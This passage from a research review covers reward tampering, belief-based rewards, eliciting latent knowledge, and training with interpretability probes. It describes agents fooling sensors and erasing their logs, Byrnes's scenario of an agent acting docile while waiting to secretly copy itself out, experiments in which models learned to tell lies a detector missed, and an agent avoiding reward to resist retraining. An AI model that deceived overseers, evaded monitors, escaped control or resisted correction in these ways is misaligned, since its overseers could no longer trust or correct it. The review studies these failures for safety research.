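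They illustrate the problem with another version of their grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent now sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds it can see in the goal area. Each visit to a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens, so it moves with the agent. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. If the agent also uses this camera to navigate, the fake diamonds hide useful information, so it has some reason not to add them. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent loses no information by covering it.

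A reward function that takes the whole history of actions and observations as input could solve the problem in principle. It could give reward only while the agent follows the correct route, which in this grid is to move one step up, move one step right, and then stop. But a designer who knew the route could simply program the agent to take it.

The alternative is to compute reward from the agent's belief state, so that observations matter only as evidence tying the beliefs to the world. This can work in the grid because a fifth fake diamond clears the pictures from the lens. The positions of the real diamonds therefore affect what the agent might see later, and tracking them helps a model predict its observations. If no possible observation depended on the real diamonds, representing them would not help the model predict anything it was trained on, and a reward based on its beliefs could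 not be about them. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function can give reward only when the belief state makes it clear that the task is finished, so the agent has to gather evidence as well as do the work.

### Heating the air or the thermometer

Suppose the greenhouse robot has two options on a cold morning. It can heat the air, which will bring the air into range with probability 0.9, or it can hold a warm cloth against the thermometer, which guarantees an in-range reading but leaves the air with only a 0.1 chance of being in range. A reward computed from the robot's beliefs about the air temperature favours heating the air, while a reward computed from the thermometer reading favours the cloth.

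| Plan | Chance that the air is in range | Expected thermometer reward | Expected belief-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the air | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| Warm only the thermometer | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The thermometer reward for heating the air is the chance of an in-range reading, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. A robot with that reward warms the thermometer, while one with the belief-based reward heats the air. After heating the air, an in-range reading would raise the robot's belief to 0.98 and an out-of-range reading would lower it to 0.53. Weighted by their chances of 0.83 and 0.17, these average 0.9, the robot's belief before the reading. After warming the thermometer, the robot would see an in-range reading whether the air was good or bad, so its belief would stay at 0.1.

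The same thing happens with any action and any sensor. Let *x* stand for "the air is in range", *h* for the history, *a* for the action and *o* for the observation that follows. The robot's later belief will be P(x | h, a, o), and the value it should expect for that belief is

Σₒ P(o | h, a) · P(x | h, a, o) = Σₒ P(x, o | h, a) = P(x | h, a)

The first step multiplies the chance of each observation by the belief it would produce, giving the joint probability of *x* and *o*. Summing over all observations gives the robot's present probability of *x*, given the action. An action that changes only the observations therefore cannot raise the expected belief. If a trick makes the robot more confident after some readings, it must make the robot less confident after others. The robot can expect a higher belief only if it chooses an action that makes good air more likely.

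This protection holds only if the robot revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, remembers what it did, and uses the same model for planning and for believing. The expectation also comes from the robot's model, so it can be wrong about the real greenhouse. In the earlier example, an in-range reading raised the robot's belief from 0.70 to 0.91 because its model left out sunlight. If the sun produces that reading every clear morning, the belief will rise to 0.91 each time, even though the robot expects it to average 0.70.

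A planner won't seek out the sun for this reason, because it does not foresee the effect. A robot that learns by trial and error from the same reward might well do so, because it would repeatedly receive 0.91 in sunny spots and raise its estimate of their value. The derivation covers only planning, so it does not rule out this behavior in a robot trained on the reward.

It does suggest that a planner would have a reason to learn about sunlight, even though its mistake earns it more reward. By the same equation, a robot that is unsure whether sunlight affects thermometers cannot expect the answer to lower its belief on average, and knowing the answer would help it decide when to turn on the heater.

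### Erasing the evidence

Now suppose the robot can warm the thermometer and then delete its record of doing so. Afterwards it finds an in-range reading and a gap in its log. If it assumes it heated the air, as it usually does on cold mornings, it will start from a belief of 0.9, and the reading will raise this to 0.98. The derivation no longer applies, because the later belief does not account for the action the robot actually took.

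| Plan | Score by the robot's later belief | Score by its present model |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the air | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Warm the thermometer and remember | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Warm the thermometer and forget | 0.98 | 0.1 |

A robot that scores each plan by the belief it will have later chooses to tamper and forget. If it instead scores plans by its present model, it heats the air, because that model predicts that the air would stay cold after tampering, whatever the robot came to believe. The two rules give identical scores as long as memory is intact, so a designer could test the robot for months without finding out which rule it uses.

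The difference does not arise for Hibbard's agent, because its utility is a function of the complete history, including its actions, and nothing in his framework can delete part of a history. A real robot, however, may be able to edit the file that stores its history. Deleting entries might not always work, since a robot that knew it had a motive to forget would have reason to distrust any gap in its log.

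The belief-based agents that Everitt and colleagues describe use their present model for scoring, much as their remedy for reward-function tampering uses the present reward function. The drawback is that models also change for good reasons. Suppose a belief state is a pair of numbers and the reward function treats the first as the probability of success. After further training, a new model might represent the same belief with the numbers in the opposite order, and the reward function would then encourage failure. An agent that foresees this may try to stop its model from changing. If it plans as though its present model will guide all its later actions, it has no reason to influence the later model. This assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

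In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard describes a related conflict. A learned model is always approximate, so any utility function that depends on it is approximate too, and designers will want both to improve as the agent gathers data. But an agent that maximises its current, approximate utility might conclude that it should remove the updates. One of his proposals is to have one system observe people and build the model without acting, and a second system act on the result. Designers can then decide how much data and computing power to use before either system acts.

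Hibbard's acting system would use its model of each person to rate possible futures, then average the ratings. The system could raise the ratings by altering the people, which brings back the problem that their later judgements may differ from their present ones. Hibbard proposes using the judgements of people as they are now, so that the system would gain nothing by changing them.

### Finding the air in the model

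These calculations depend on the robot's model having an entry for "the air is in range" and on the reward function being able to find it. But a model that a robot has learned for itself has no labels. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can write the utility function directly. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, no model-based utility is possible. The physical world is partly known, so Hibbard proposes that the designer write specifications, such as a description or a set of photographs, which the agent matches against structures in its model. In his example, the utility function gives 1 when John Smith is healthy, so the agent must find both John Smith and his health in its model.

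In the other toy example in *Model-based Utility Functions*, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed". The agent's model has three hidden variables, and the agent observes two of them through its senses, so the description fits exactly one. In a larger model, it might fit several variables or none. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work. He assumes that the agent has some method of matching them to its model, but he doesn't describe the method.

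A specification could easily match the wrong part of the model. Suppose a greenhouse robot's reward is specified as "the temperature that the thermometer measures". In an accurate model, the best match is the temperature of the thermometer's own bulb, so the robot would have a belief-based reward for something that a warm cloth can change. The specification has to distinguish the bulb from the air. A reward signal has the same ambiguity, but here the ambiguity is about which part of the model the specification refers to.

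An agent can do harm without deceiving itself if its model of the world is wrong or its reward function is badly matched to that model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair, which he regards as a much simpler failure than wireheading. The reward function can also evaluate an accurate model incorrectly. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might then exploit the error by entering belief states that the reward function wrongly scores as success.

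### When the model changes

Even if a goal correctly matches part of an agent's model, it may stop matching when the model changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a particular temperature. The agent learned classical physics, so it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, so its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. He calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. An agent whose goal concerns only its inputs would avoid the crisis, but de Blanc rejects that solution because designers care about the world outside, and the agent may try to manipulate its inputs.

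His method translates the goal. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one and U the utility function on O₀. He looks for a map φ that takes each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to, U(φ(s)). To find φ, he also defines a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the answer back should give nearly the same result as predicting it in the new model:

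φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁

where T₀ and T₁ are the two models' predictions for the same action. The reverse should hold too, and the models should agree about what the agent will see. A search program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as possible.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. It can see when it is at either end but cannot tell the middle positions apart. In the best of ten searches, each end of the new corridor mapped to the same end of the old one, and the central position mapped about equally to the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, which is the intuitive result.

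The example is an easy one for the method because the agent can see the ends. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the centre. It is hard to say whether that is right. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and offers it mainly to get other people to work on the problem.

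Matching the models by their predictions can also give the wrong translation. Suppose the robot's old model has a single air temperature, and its new one separates the warm air under the roof, where the thermometer hangs, from the cold air around the plants. The old variable predicted the thermometer's readings, so a map that preserves those predictions will translate "the air" as the air under the roof. The grower meant the air around the plants, but the robot can't learn this from either model's predictions.

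### Things that exist only in someone's head

The grower also has a world model, and the robot's reward is supposed to express what the grower wants. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes why this is difficult. People care about things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the light reaching their eyes. They want those things to actually be a certain way, not just to believe that they are. But those things are variables in the person's own model, and the world may contain nothing that corresponds to them. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful machine should do.

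Asking people to judge outcomes does not solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice the killings in worlds where no one reported them. The AI could conclude that people want massacres kept out of the news. Asking people to rank actions instead would require them to predict the effects of those actions, including actions they cannot describe in their own models of the world. Observing people's choices also fails, because a person may care about strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

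The AI may therefore predict the world badly if it uses the person's model, but its own model may not define the things the person cares about. A grower who wants the greenhouse air to be "fresh" might mean low humidity, plenty of carbon dioxide, or something no measurement would identify. Wentworth does think some ideas refer to real patterns. The idea of a tree is useful for prediction because you can learn about other trees by examining one, and even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern.

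A review below Wentworth's post compares the problem to de Blanc's and sketches a way to define goals that survive learning. The designer starts with a coarse model that contains the things the person cares about but leaves much of their behaviour open. The agent then considers only detailed hypotheses that come with a map from their own states to the states of the coarse model. The utility of a detailed state is the utility of the coarse state it maps to. For the greenhouse, the coarse model might include only whether the air around the plants is in range and that heaters tend to warm it. Theories with or without atoms could both qualify. The agent never has to translate its goal after learning a new theory, because every hypothesis it considers already has a map. The designer still has to get the coarse model right, and the review leaves open what happens when two hypotheses fit all the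 observations but map to different coarse states.

### A reporter for the diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could learn what a more capable model has worked out. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a vault containing a diamond, a camera, and machinery too complicated for people to operate. An AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the sequence whose video looks best. Some sequences will keep the diamond safe, but others will replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce videos that look just as good. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano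 and colleagues don't want safety to depend on keeping the sensors ahead of the AI's ability to fool them.

The predictor must in some sense account for the tampering to predict what the altered camera will show. People therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it will also answer honestly in cases they cannot judge.

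Two quite different reporters would pass that training. Suppose a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor represents what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's representation and converts its position into the person's terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude. Both give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so correct training answers cannot distinguish them. If people make even a few mistakes in their answers, the human simulator fits the answers better, because it makes the same mistakes. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, and this one gives no assurance of that, though they do not claim that training will produce the human simulator.

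The grower faces the same choice of reporters. If the reward is a direct translator's answer to "Is the air in range?", it is the belief-based reward assumed in the earlier calculations. If the reward comes from a human simulator, the robot earns it for whatever would convince the grower, so putting the warm cloth on the thermometer would again earn reward. Simply questioning the robot would not show which reporter the grower had, although EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes some version of asking the model what it thinks as the most common approach.

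Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. Late that year, ARC proposed checking whether a prediction that the diamond is safe arises by the same mechanism as it did in trusted cases, and raising an alarm if it does not. This check would not require working out what the predictor's internal states mean.

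### A fixed cost on a learned model

The best-known design for an agent that scores the states in its own model comes from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* in 2022. A perception module turns sensor data into a representation *s* of the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how *s* will change after each action. A cost module then gives each state a number, with lower numbers for better states:

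C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The designers fix the intrinsic cost (IC) in advance, and it plays the part that pain and hunger play in animals. The trainable critic (TC) learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost over the states it predicts. LeCun makes the intrinsic cost unchangeable so that the agent's behaviour cannot drift as it learns.

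Fixing the cost does not fix what it refers to, because the representation *s* is learned. Nobody can say before training which numbers in *s* will represent the air temperature. Designers could train the perception module first, work out how it represents temperature, and then fix the cost. But if perception goes on learning, the fixed cost may be computed from numbers that now represent something else, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of the reversed pair. To prevent this, designers would have to freeze the representation as well or keep updating the cost, and either would give up part of what LeCun wants.

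LeCun suggests intrinsic costs that would make the agent seek human company and respond to joy in the people around it. Steven Byrnes objected in 2023 that this leaves the main safety problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to write such costs so that the agent cares about people. For example, a cost based on signs of joy might be lowest when everyone nearby has a fixed smile. LeCun has since described his approach as objective-driven AI, in which additional costs act as guardrails on whatever task a person sets. Each guardrail must also be linked to the part of the learned model that represents what it is meant to track.

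Researchers have made more progress on the world model than on the cost module. In 2025 LeCun's colleagues at Meta published V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of footage to predict video in an abstract representation. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, a version of it planned movements for robot arms in two laboratories where no training data had been collected, and the arms picked up and moved objects. LeCun left Meta at the end of that year to found a company that builds world models.

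The cost function in those robot experiments measured how far the robot's predicted representation was from that of a photograph showing the result the researchers wanted. The robot chose actions to make this difference as small as possible. This works well for moving a cup across a table, because a picture of the cup in the right place is good evidence that the cup is there. But if a grower supplied a photograph of the thermometer at 20 °C, the robot could match it by warming the thermometer with a cloth instead of heating the air.

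## Rewards read from a network's internal activity

A robot that warms the thermometer to match a photograph may still represent in its network that the air is cold. With a tool that could find this representation, the grower could make the reward depend on it. Steven Byrnes has made the fullest argument for basing rewards on a network's internal activity. His reply to Silver and Sutton ended with a search for rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking.

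### A penalty for getting caught

Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. He takes the name from a school of psychology that refused to discuss thoughts and feelings. Nearly every reward function in the literature is behaviorist, including a game score and a learned reward model that receives only the text a language model writes. Curiosity rewards are an exception because they depend on what the agent predicted, though Byrnes thinks they make an agent's goals harder to control. Behaviorist rewards are roughly what this report calls physical rewards.

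If a developer wants to penalise lying, a behaviorist reward function can apply the penalty only when something reveals the lie, so a penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught lying. In a hypothetical case, an agent has ten chances to lie, each lie earns it 1 point, and overseers would notice eight of the ten, so the other two would go unpenalised.

| What the agent does | Total reward if the penalty is 4 | Total reward if the penalty is 40 |
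|---|---|---|
| Never lies | 0 | 0 |
| Always lies | −22 | −310 |
| Lies only when nobody will notice | 2 | 2 |

A harsher penalty makes constant lying much worse but has no effect on the agent that lies only when nobody will notice.

### From small lies to scheming

Byrnes argues that behaviorist rewards will eventually lead to scheming, by which he means pretending to be cooperative while secretly looking for a chance to do something extremely harmful. His argument has roughly five steps:

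1. Reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that score well on their reward function.
2. An agent can learn to follow a rule only by sometimes breaking it, and no overseer catches every violation.
3. Training therefore supports "follow the rule" inconsistently and "follow the rule unless you can get away with breaking it" consistently. Over time, the agent's motivation settles on the version with the exception.
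4. A capable agent will apply this to larger opportunities. A secret copy of itself on the internet, with money and computers, would help it towards almost any goal, whether that is winning video games or writing a great scientific paper.
5. The agent would therefore release such a copy if it were sure of getting away with it, and would act docile until then.

Byrnes's conclusion is about what the agent would do if it had a safe opportunity, and he does not claim that it will have one. He also says the argument isn't airtight, because learning algorithms often fail to find the best strategy. Like his reply to Silver and Sutton, the argument is mainly about future agents, not today's language models.

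Developers could try to block the third step by staging fake opportunities and punishing the agent for taking them. Byrnes replies by comparing the agent to a prisoner whom guards have punished for several failed escapes. If a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, he will walk out, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail and did not make him like prison. But the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, while an agent's wants come largely from its training. The analogy holds only if the agent has already benefited from violations that nobody noticed, so the argument depends heavily on the second step.

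Another objection is that training might favour "follow the rule" because it is simpler. Byrnes points out that existing programs can learn rules with exceptions, for example that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad unless the ghost has turned blue. He thinks simplicity would matter only if the agent had no evidence either way, and it will have seen that unnoticed violations lead to reward.

Overseers might also improve as fast as the agent. A commenter on the post suggested starting with a trustworthy human and using each trustworthy AI to help oversee the next. Byrnes agreed that this was a valid counterargument and revised the passage. He now grants that AI assistants might keep an agent of similar ability from going far wrong. But he expects them to miss some violations, and those would still teach the agent that it benefits from not getting caught. He doesn't estimate how many missed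 violations this would take. An agent that got away with one lie in 10,000 would have far fewer examples to learn from than the agent in the table.

The last objection is that developers have trained language models on human feedback for years without producing models that plot coups. Byrnes replies that this training is weak and rewards short tasks, and that most of the models' ability comes from their initial training on text. He adds that models rewarded for checked results have often lied and cheated, and that more of this training could dilute the good behaviour they learned from text. He is forecasting how agents trained in a different way would behave, so the record of feedback training so far is weak evidence against his argument.

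### Distress about distant aliens

*Reward Function Design* (2025) proposes that the brain's reward system takes some of its input from a person's thoughts, and that compassion, pride and the wish to follow norms all work this way. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being offering him a button that would get his spouse a small bubble tea but vaporise a planet of happy aliens, too far away for anyone on Earth ever to find out. A behaviorist reward function would respond only to the tea. Byrnes would refuse to press the button, and he thinks this is because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself immediately unpleasant, like stubbing a toe.

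He uses the example of a spider to explain why a brain might need this. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that has crawled behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people could stop the feeling by closing their eyes. The brain could instead have a predictor that learns which thoughts accompany the sight of a spider, then triggers the same unpleasant signal when similar thoughts occur with no spider in view.

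For compassion, the built-in detectors would respond to human faces, voices and touch. Byrnes suggests that the predictor learns only while these detectors show that somebody is present. At other times it stops learning but still responds to thoughts about people. A toy version of the rule might be

w ← w + αg(y − w·z)z

where *z* is the activity in the person's world model, w·z is the predictor's output, *y* is the signal from the built-in detectors, and α sets the speed of learning. The switch *g* is 1 when somebody is present and 0 otherwise. Without the switch, every thought about an absent friend would come with a *y* of 0, and the predictor would gradually learn that absent friends don't matter.

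This is a hypothesis, and Byrnes calls his account oversimplified. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) adds that human social instincts are less reliably kind in practice than they seem in theory. One commenter there doubts that the brain has any such system for something as complicated as caring about another being's state of mind.

### Turning a probe into a reward

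Designers of an artificial network can record its activity directly. They run the network on examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, and save the activations *z* from one or more layers. They then fit a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability. In the simplest case this is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

where fitting adjusts the weights *w* and the number *b* until *p* is high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones. During training, the probe scores new answers. Its score can serve as the reward, multiply another reward, or decide which answers earn anything at all.

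Designers also choose which network the probe reads. If it reads the model in training, the reward is activation-based. In the next three experiments, the researchers instead gave that model's written answers to a frozen copy of the original model and ran the probe on the copy's activity. As with any frozen grader, this makes the rewards physical, and Byrnes would presumably have to call them behaviorist. The experiments show how useful a probe can be as a supervisor, but they don't test his idea of rewarding an agent for its own thoughts.

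### Fewer invented facts

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. In *intentional design*, Goodfire describes ordinary training as guessing and checking, with no way to steer it while it runs, and proposes steering it with continuous feedback.

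Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model with 12 billion parameters, wrote long answers about biology, law, history and other subjects. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims and checked them with web searches, and the researchers trained probes to predict its verdicts. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes estimated whether a retraction or correction had dealt with the problem. The reward was this estimate multiplied by scores for clear and relevant writing.

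After 360 updates, the complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. It generated 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and used the best. Of the 58 percentage points, only 10 came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. The other 35 came from inserting them while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more careful. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model produced roughly 31 per cent fewer hallucinations, so much of the benefit did not depend on the reward.

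The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve simply by saying less. Scoring the first 300 updates with the probes cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. They also had Gemma grade its own corrections in words. When the system could choose among 256 responses, choosing by probe was nearly 15 percentage points more successful than choosing by Gemma's grades. Gemma's internal activity therefore contained information about its corrections that was missing from its written grades.

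### When a lie detector produced honest models

In *Features as Rewards*, the best way to earn the reward was to fix false claims. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a harder test in which lies that a detector missed earned the highest reward. Cundy and Gleave built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one question, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

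Their detector was a simple probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted on 5 per cent of the examples. For the rest, they simulated human raters who like convincing lies. A lie the detector missed scored 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. They then trained models on the resulting preferences.

If the detector catches a share *d* of the lies, an average lie is worth

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

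which is more than the 1 for telling the truth only when *d* is below a third. A model that couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss should therefore become honest once the detector caught more than about a third of them. With GRPO, however, the models lied in over 85 per cent of their answers when the detector caught fewer than roughly 70 per cent of lies. They must have learned to favour the lies that it missed, as Byrnes's third step predicts.

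Other models in the same study were mostly honest. DPO, the other training method in the table, trains the model on fixed pairs of answers instead of its own attempts.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught when labelling | Lies in the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Three conditions favoured honesty:

- **An accurate detector.** Cundy and Gleave recommend one that catches more than 90 per cent of lies. Theirs caught about 68 per cent when it wrongly flagged one truthful answer in 1,000, and about 91 per cent when it wrongly flagged one in 100.
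- **Less exploration.** Models trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25 per cent of their answers at realistic detection rates, probably because they had little chance to find out which lies would pass.
- **A strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model.** With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, the share of deceptive answers fell towards zero as this penalty increased.

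They also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training, to check whether the model has adapted to the one used for labelling.

These conditions may be hard to meet in larger systems. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models have been using weaker and weaker penalties of this kind, and they expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters and had learned to be honest before the experiment. A more accurate reward model generally made the trained model more deceptive at a given detection rate, because it reflected more accurately which lies would be rewarded.

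### A probe that still worked after training

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) checked whether a probe remained accurate after being used as part of a reward. They wanted to reduce padding, the reasoning a model writes after it can already give the right answer. To label examples, they interrupted a model after each step of its reasoning, made it answer at once, and counted every step after the first correct answer as padding. During training, a correct solution received no reward if the probe's padding score for its reasoning was too high.

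On a set of 131 programming problems, the share of solutions that the probe flagged fell from 26.7 to 7.6 per cent. The researchers then labelled new solutions by the interruption method, and the probe still separated padded from unpadded reasoning perfectly. A judge model that never saw the probe's scores rated 73 per cent of the trained model's solutions as free of padding, compared with 49 per cent for a model trained without the probe. A penalty on length instead raised the flagged share to 37.4 per cent.

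The benefit was smaller by other measures. When a second judge compared solutions in pairs, it found the ordinary model's reasoning more padded only 57 per cent of the time. At the end of training, the model trained with the probe solved 24 of the 131 problems, and the one trained without it solved 28. Parekh and Goyal report a gain in accuracy on these problems, but they compare the highest score each model reached during training.

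### Training against the instrument

In 2022 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the main objection to all such rewards: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." A model rewarded according to a detector's output may behave better, or it may continue the same behavior in a form the detector misses. The scores improve in both cases, but in the second, developers also lose a tool they could have used to discover the problem. For this reason, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the Most Forbidden Technique".

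Byrnes agrees that reading rewards from a language model's internal activity is almost certainly a very bad idea, but thinks a more brain-like design could avoid the most direct form of the problem. In *Reward Is Not Enough* he imagines Ned, whose redesigned brain responds to a bad experience by changing every connection that contributed to it. On a camping trip, Ned hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The changes make him less keen on camping, as intended, but also less likely to open his eyes or recognise a spider.

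Byrnes's remedy is to let reward shape only what an agent wants, while prediction errors shape what it believes. The reward could then depend on a detector's reading of the beliefs without directly pushing them to become unreadable. He also suggests a separate reward for the part of an agent that talks to people, based only on how clearly and honestly it communicates. But a week after publishing his 2026 defence of the idea, he added a correction saying that if an agent happens to try a deceptive plan that the detector misses, the reward will still make it more likely to repeat that plan. Language models also don't keep beliefs and desires in separate places. A commenter proposed applying such rewards only to the parameters responsible for desires, but admitted that such parameters may not exist.

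A frozen copy provides part of this separation. Training can't alter the network that the probe reads, so the model in training gains nothing by disguising its own activity. Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen one, though they warn that this might change with more training. But the model can still learn to write text that the probe misclassifies. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read a frozen network, and training with a weak version of it still produced deceptive models.

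Researchers disagree about whether to study these methods. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends the research. It suggests that opponents may fear that leading companies would adopt the methods, which would break the tools auditors need to check whether a model is scheming.

### What the labels measure

The labels used to fit a probe tie its score to the world. In *Features as Rewards*, this link to the facts is indirect, because Gemini labeled claims using web pages, the probe was fitted to those labels, and the probe's score set the reward. If Gemini labels a certain kind of false claim as true, the probe will learn to do the same. Prasad and colleagues also used Gemini to measure the final results, so the measurement would repeat any such mistake. They checked samples by hand to guard against this.

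The labels in the other two experiments are easier to get right but cover less. Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only if it contradicts information given earlier in the conversation, so a label can be correct even if that information is false. Parekh and Goyal use an answer key to label when a model could first give the right answer. They note that these labels don't show whether the written reasoning is valid or whether it caused the answer.

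The grower would have a similar problem when fitting a probe for "the air is in range". Suppose the grower labels 1,000 moments using the wall thermometer, and in 50 of them the sun has warmed the thermometer while the air is cold. The robot's network may represent both the air temperature and the thermometer reading. A probe for the reading can match all 1,000 labels, while a probe for the air temperature can match only 950, so fitting favours the reading. If the labels come from an accurate, shaded thermometer instead, the totals are reversed. The two probes differ only in those 50 moments, just as an honest reporter of a model's knowledge differs from a merely convincing one only where people's judgement fails.

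Accurate labels can also go out of date if the probe reads a network that is still learning. Byrnes's hypothesis about compassion suggests that the grower could update the probe whenever a shaded reading was available and leave it fixed the rest of the time, so that it never learned from the wall thermometer. Some of those readings would have to come from cold, sunny mornings, because a probe updated only on other days could follow the wall thermometer and still match every label.

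## What a trained agent comes to pursue

Accurate labels for the probe would determine what earns the robot its reward, but not what the robot comes to want. The arguments about Cohen and colleagues' camera and the reward-seeker's delusion box both rest on the assumption that the agent already wants reward, and training may not produce such an agent.

### What an update changes

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that people who expect trained agents to want reward have misunderstood what reward does in training. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, a family of learning algorithms that includes PPO. In the simplest of them, the agent takes an action *a* after a history *h*, a return G follows, and the algorithm changes the network's parameters θ:

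θ ← θ + αG ∇ ln π(a | h)

The last factor is the change in the parameters that would most increase the probability of that action after that history. It depends on the calculations inside the network that led to the action. The return G determines only how far to move the parameters in that direction, or in the opposite direction if G is negative. If a robot drops a can in a bin because it recognised the can and the bin, the reward strengthens that recognition and the movement it led to. The reward strengthens thoughts about reward only if they helped to produce the action.

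Turner illustrates this with someone who goes for pizza with friends. The taste strengthens whatever thoughts led to the pizza, such as "the shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends". If the person had instead been thinking about how the pizza would set off their reward circuitry, the same meal and the same reward would have made them a little more inclined to act for the sake of reward.

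Suppose the tidying robot later discovers that a person delivers its rewards by pressing a button. If the robot wants cans in bins, it has no obvious reason to seize the button. It also has a reason not to, because the reward for pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and fewer cans would reach the bins. Everitt and colleagues' protective agent guards its reward function for a similar reason.

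Turner argues that keeping the policies that earn the most reward need not give developers policies that aim at reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always comes with it. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy do little to show otherwise, since they require the agent to try everything often enough, including whatever it would rather avoid.

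### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who helped pose the diamond-vault problem, disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. He thought that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would tend to score better by choosing the actions it expected would be rewarded than by trying to do the task. The two policies differ wherever the reward is imperfect, which it nearly always is. Training tends to produce whatever scores better, so he usually expected it to arrive at the reward-seeking policy over time.

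Christiano granted that this was not a theorem and that training does not always find the best policy, but he saw no special reason for training to miss this one. He suggested that, by Turner's reasoning, it should be surprising that a language model ever uses the meanings of words, since it presumably began with only statistical associations between them. He also considered people weak evidence, because much happens in a human brain besides reinforcement learning.

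Turner answered that an update builds on what the network was representing when it acted. An agent that learns to leave mazes has to distinguish exits from walls, so it learns to represent them. It doesn't similarly need to represent the place in a computer's memory where its reward is stored. He also imagined an agent that had learned to like raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and could now reach a blueberry worth 100. If it foresaw that eating the blueberry would retrain it to seek blueberries, it could stay away. Another commenter objected that an agent able to foresee the retraining could also foresee the reward of 100, and that existing planning programs would go for the blueberry.

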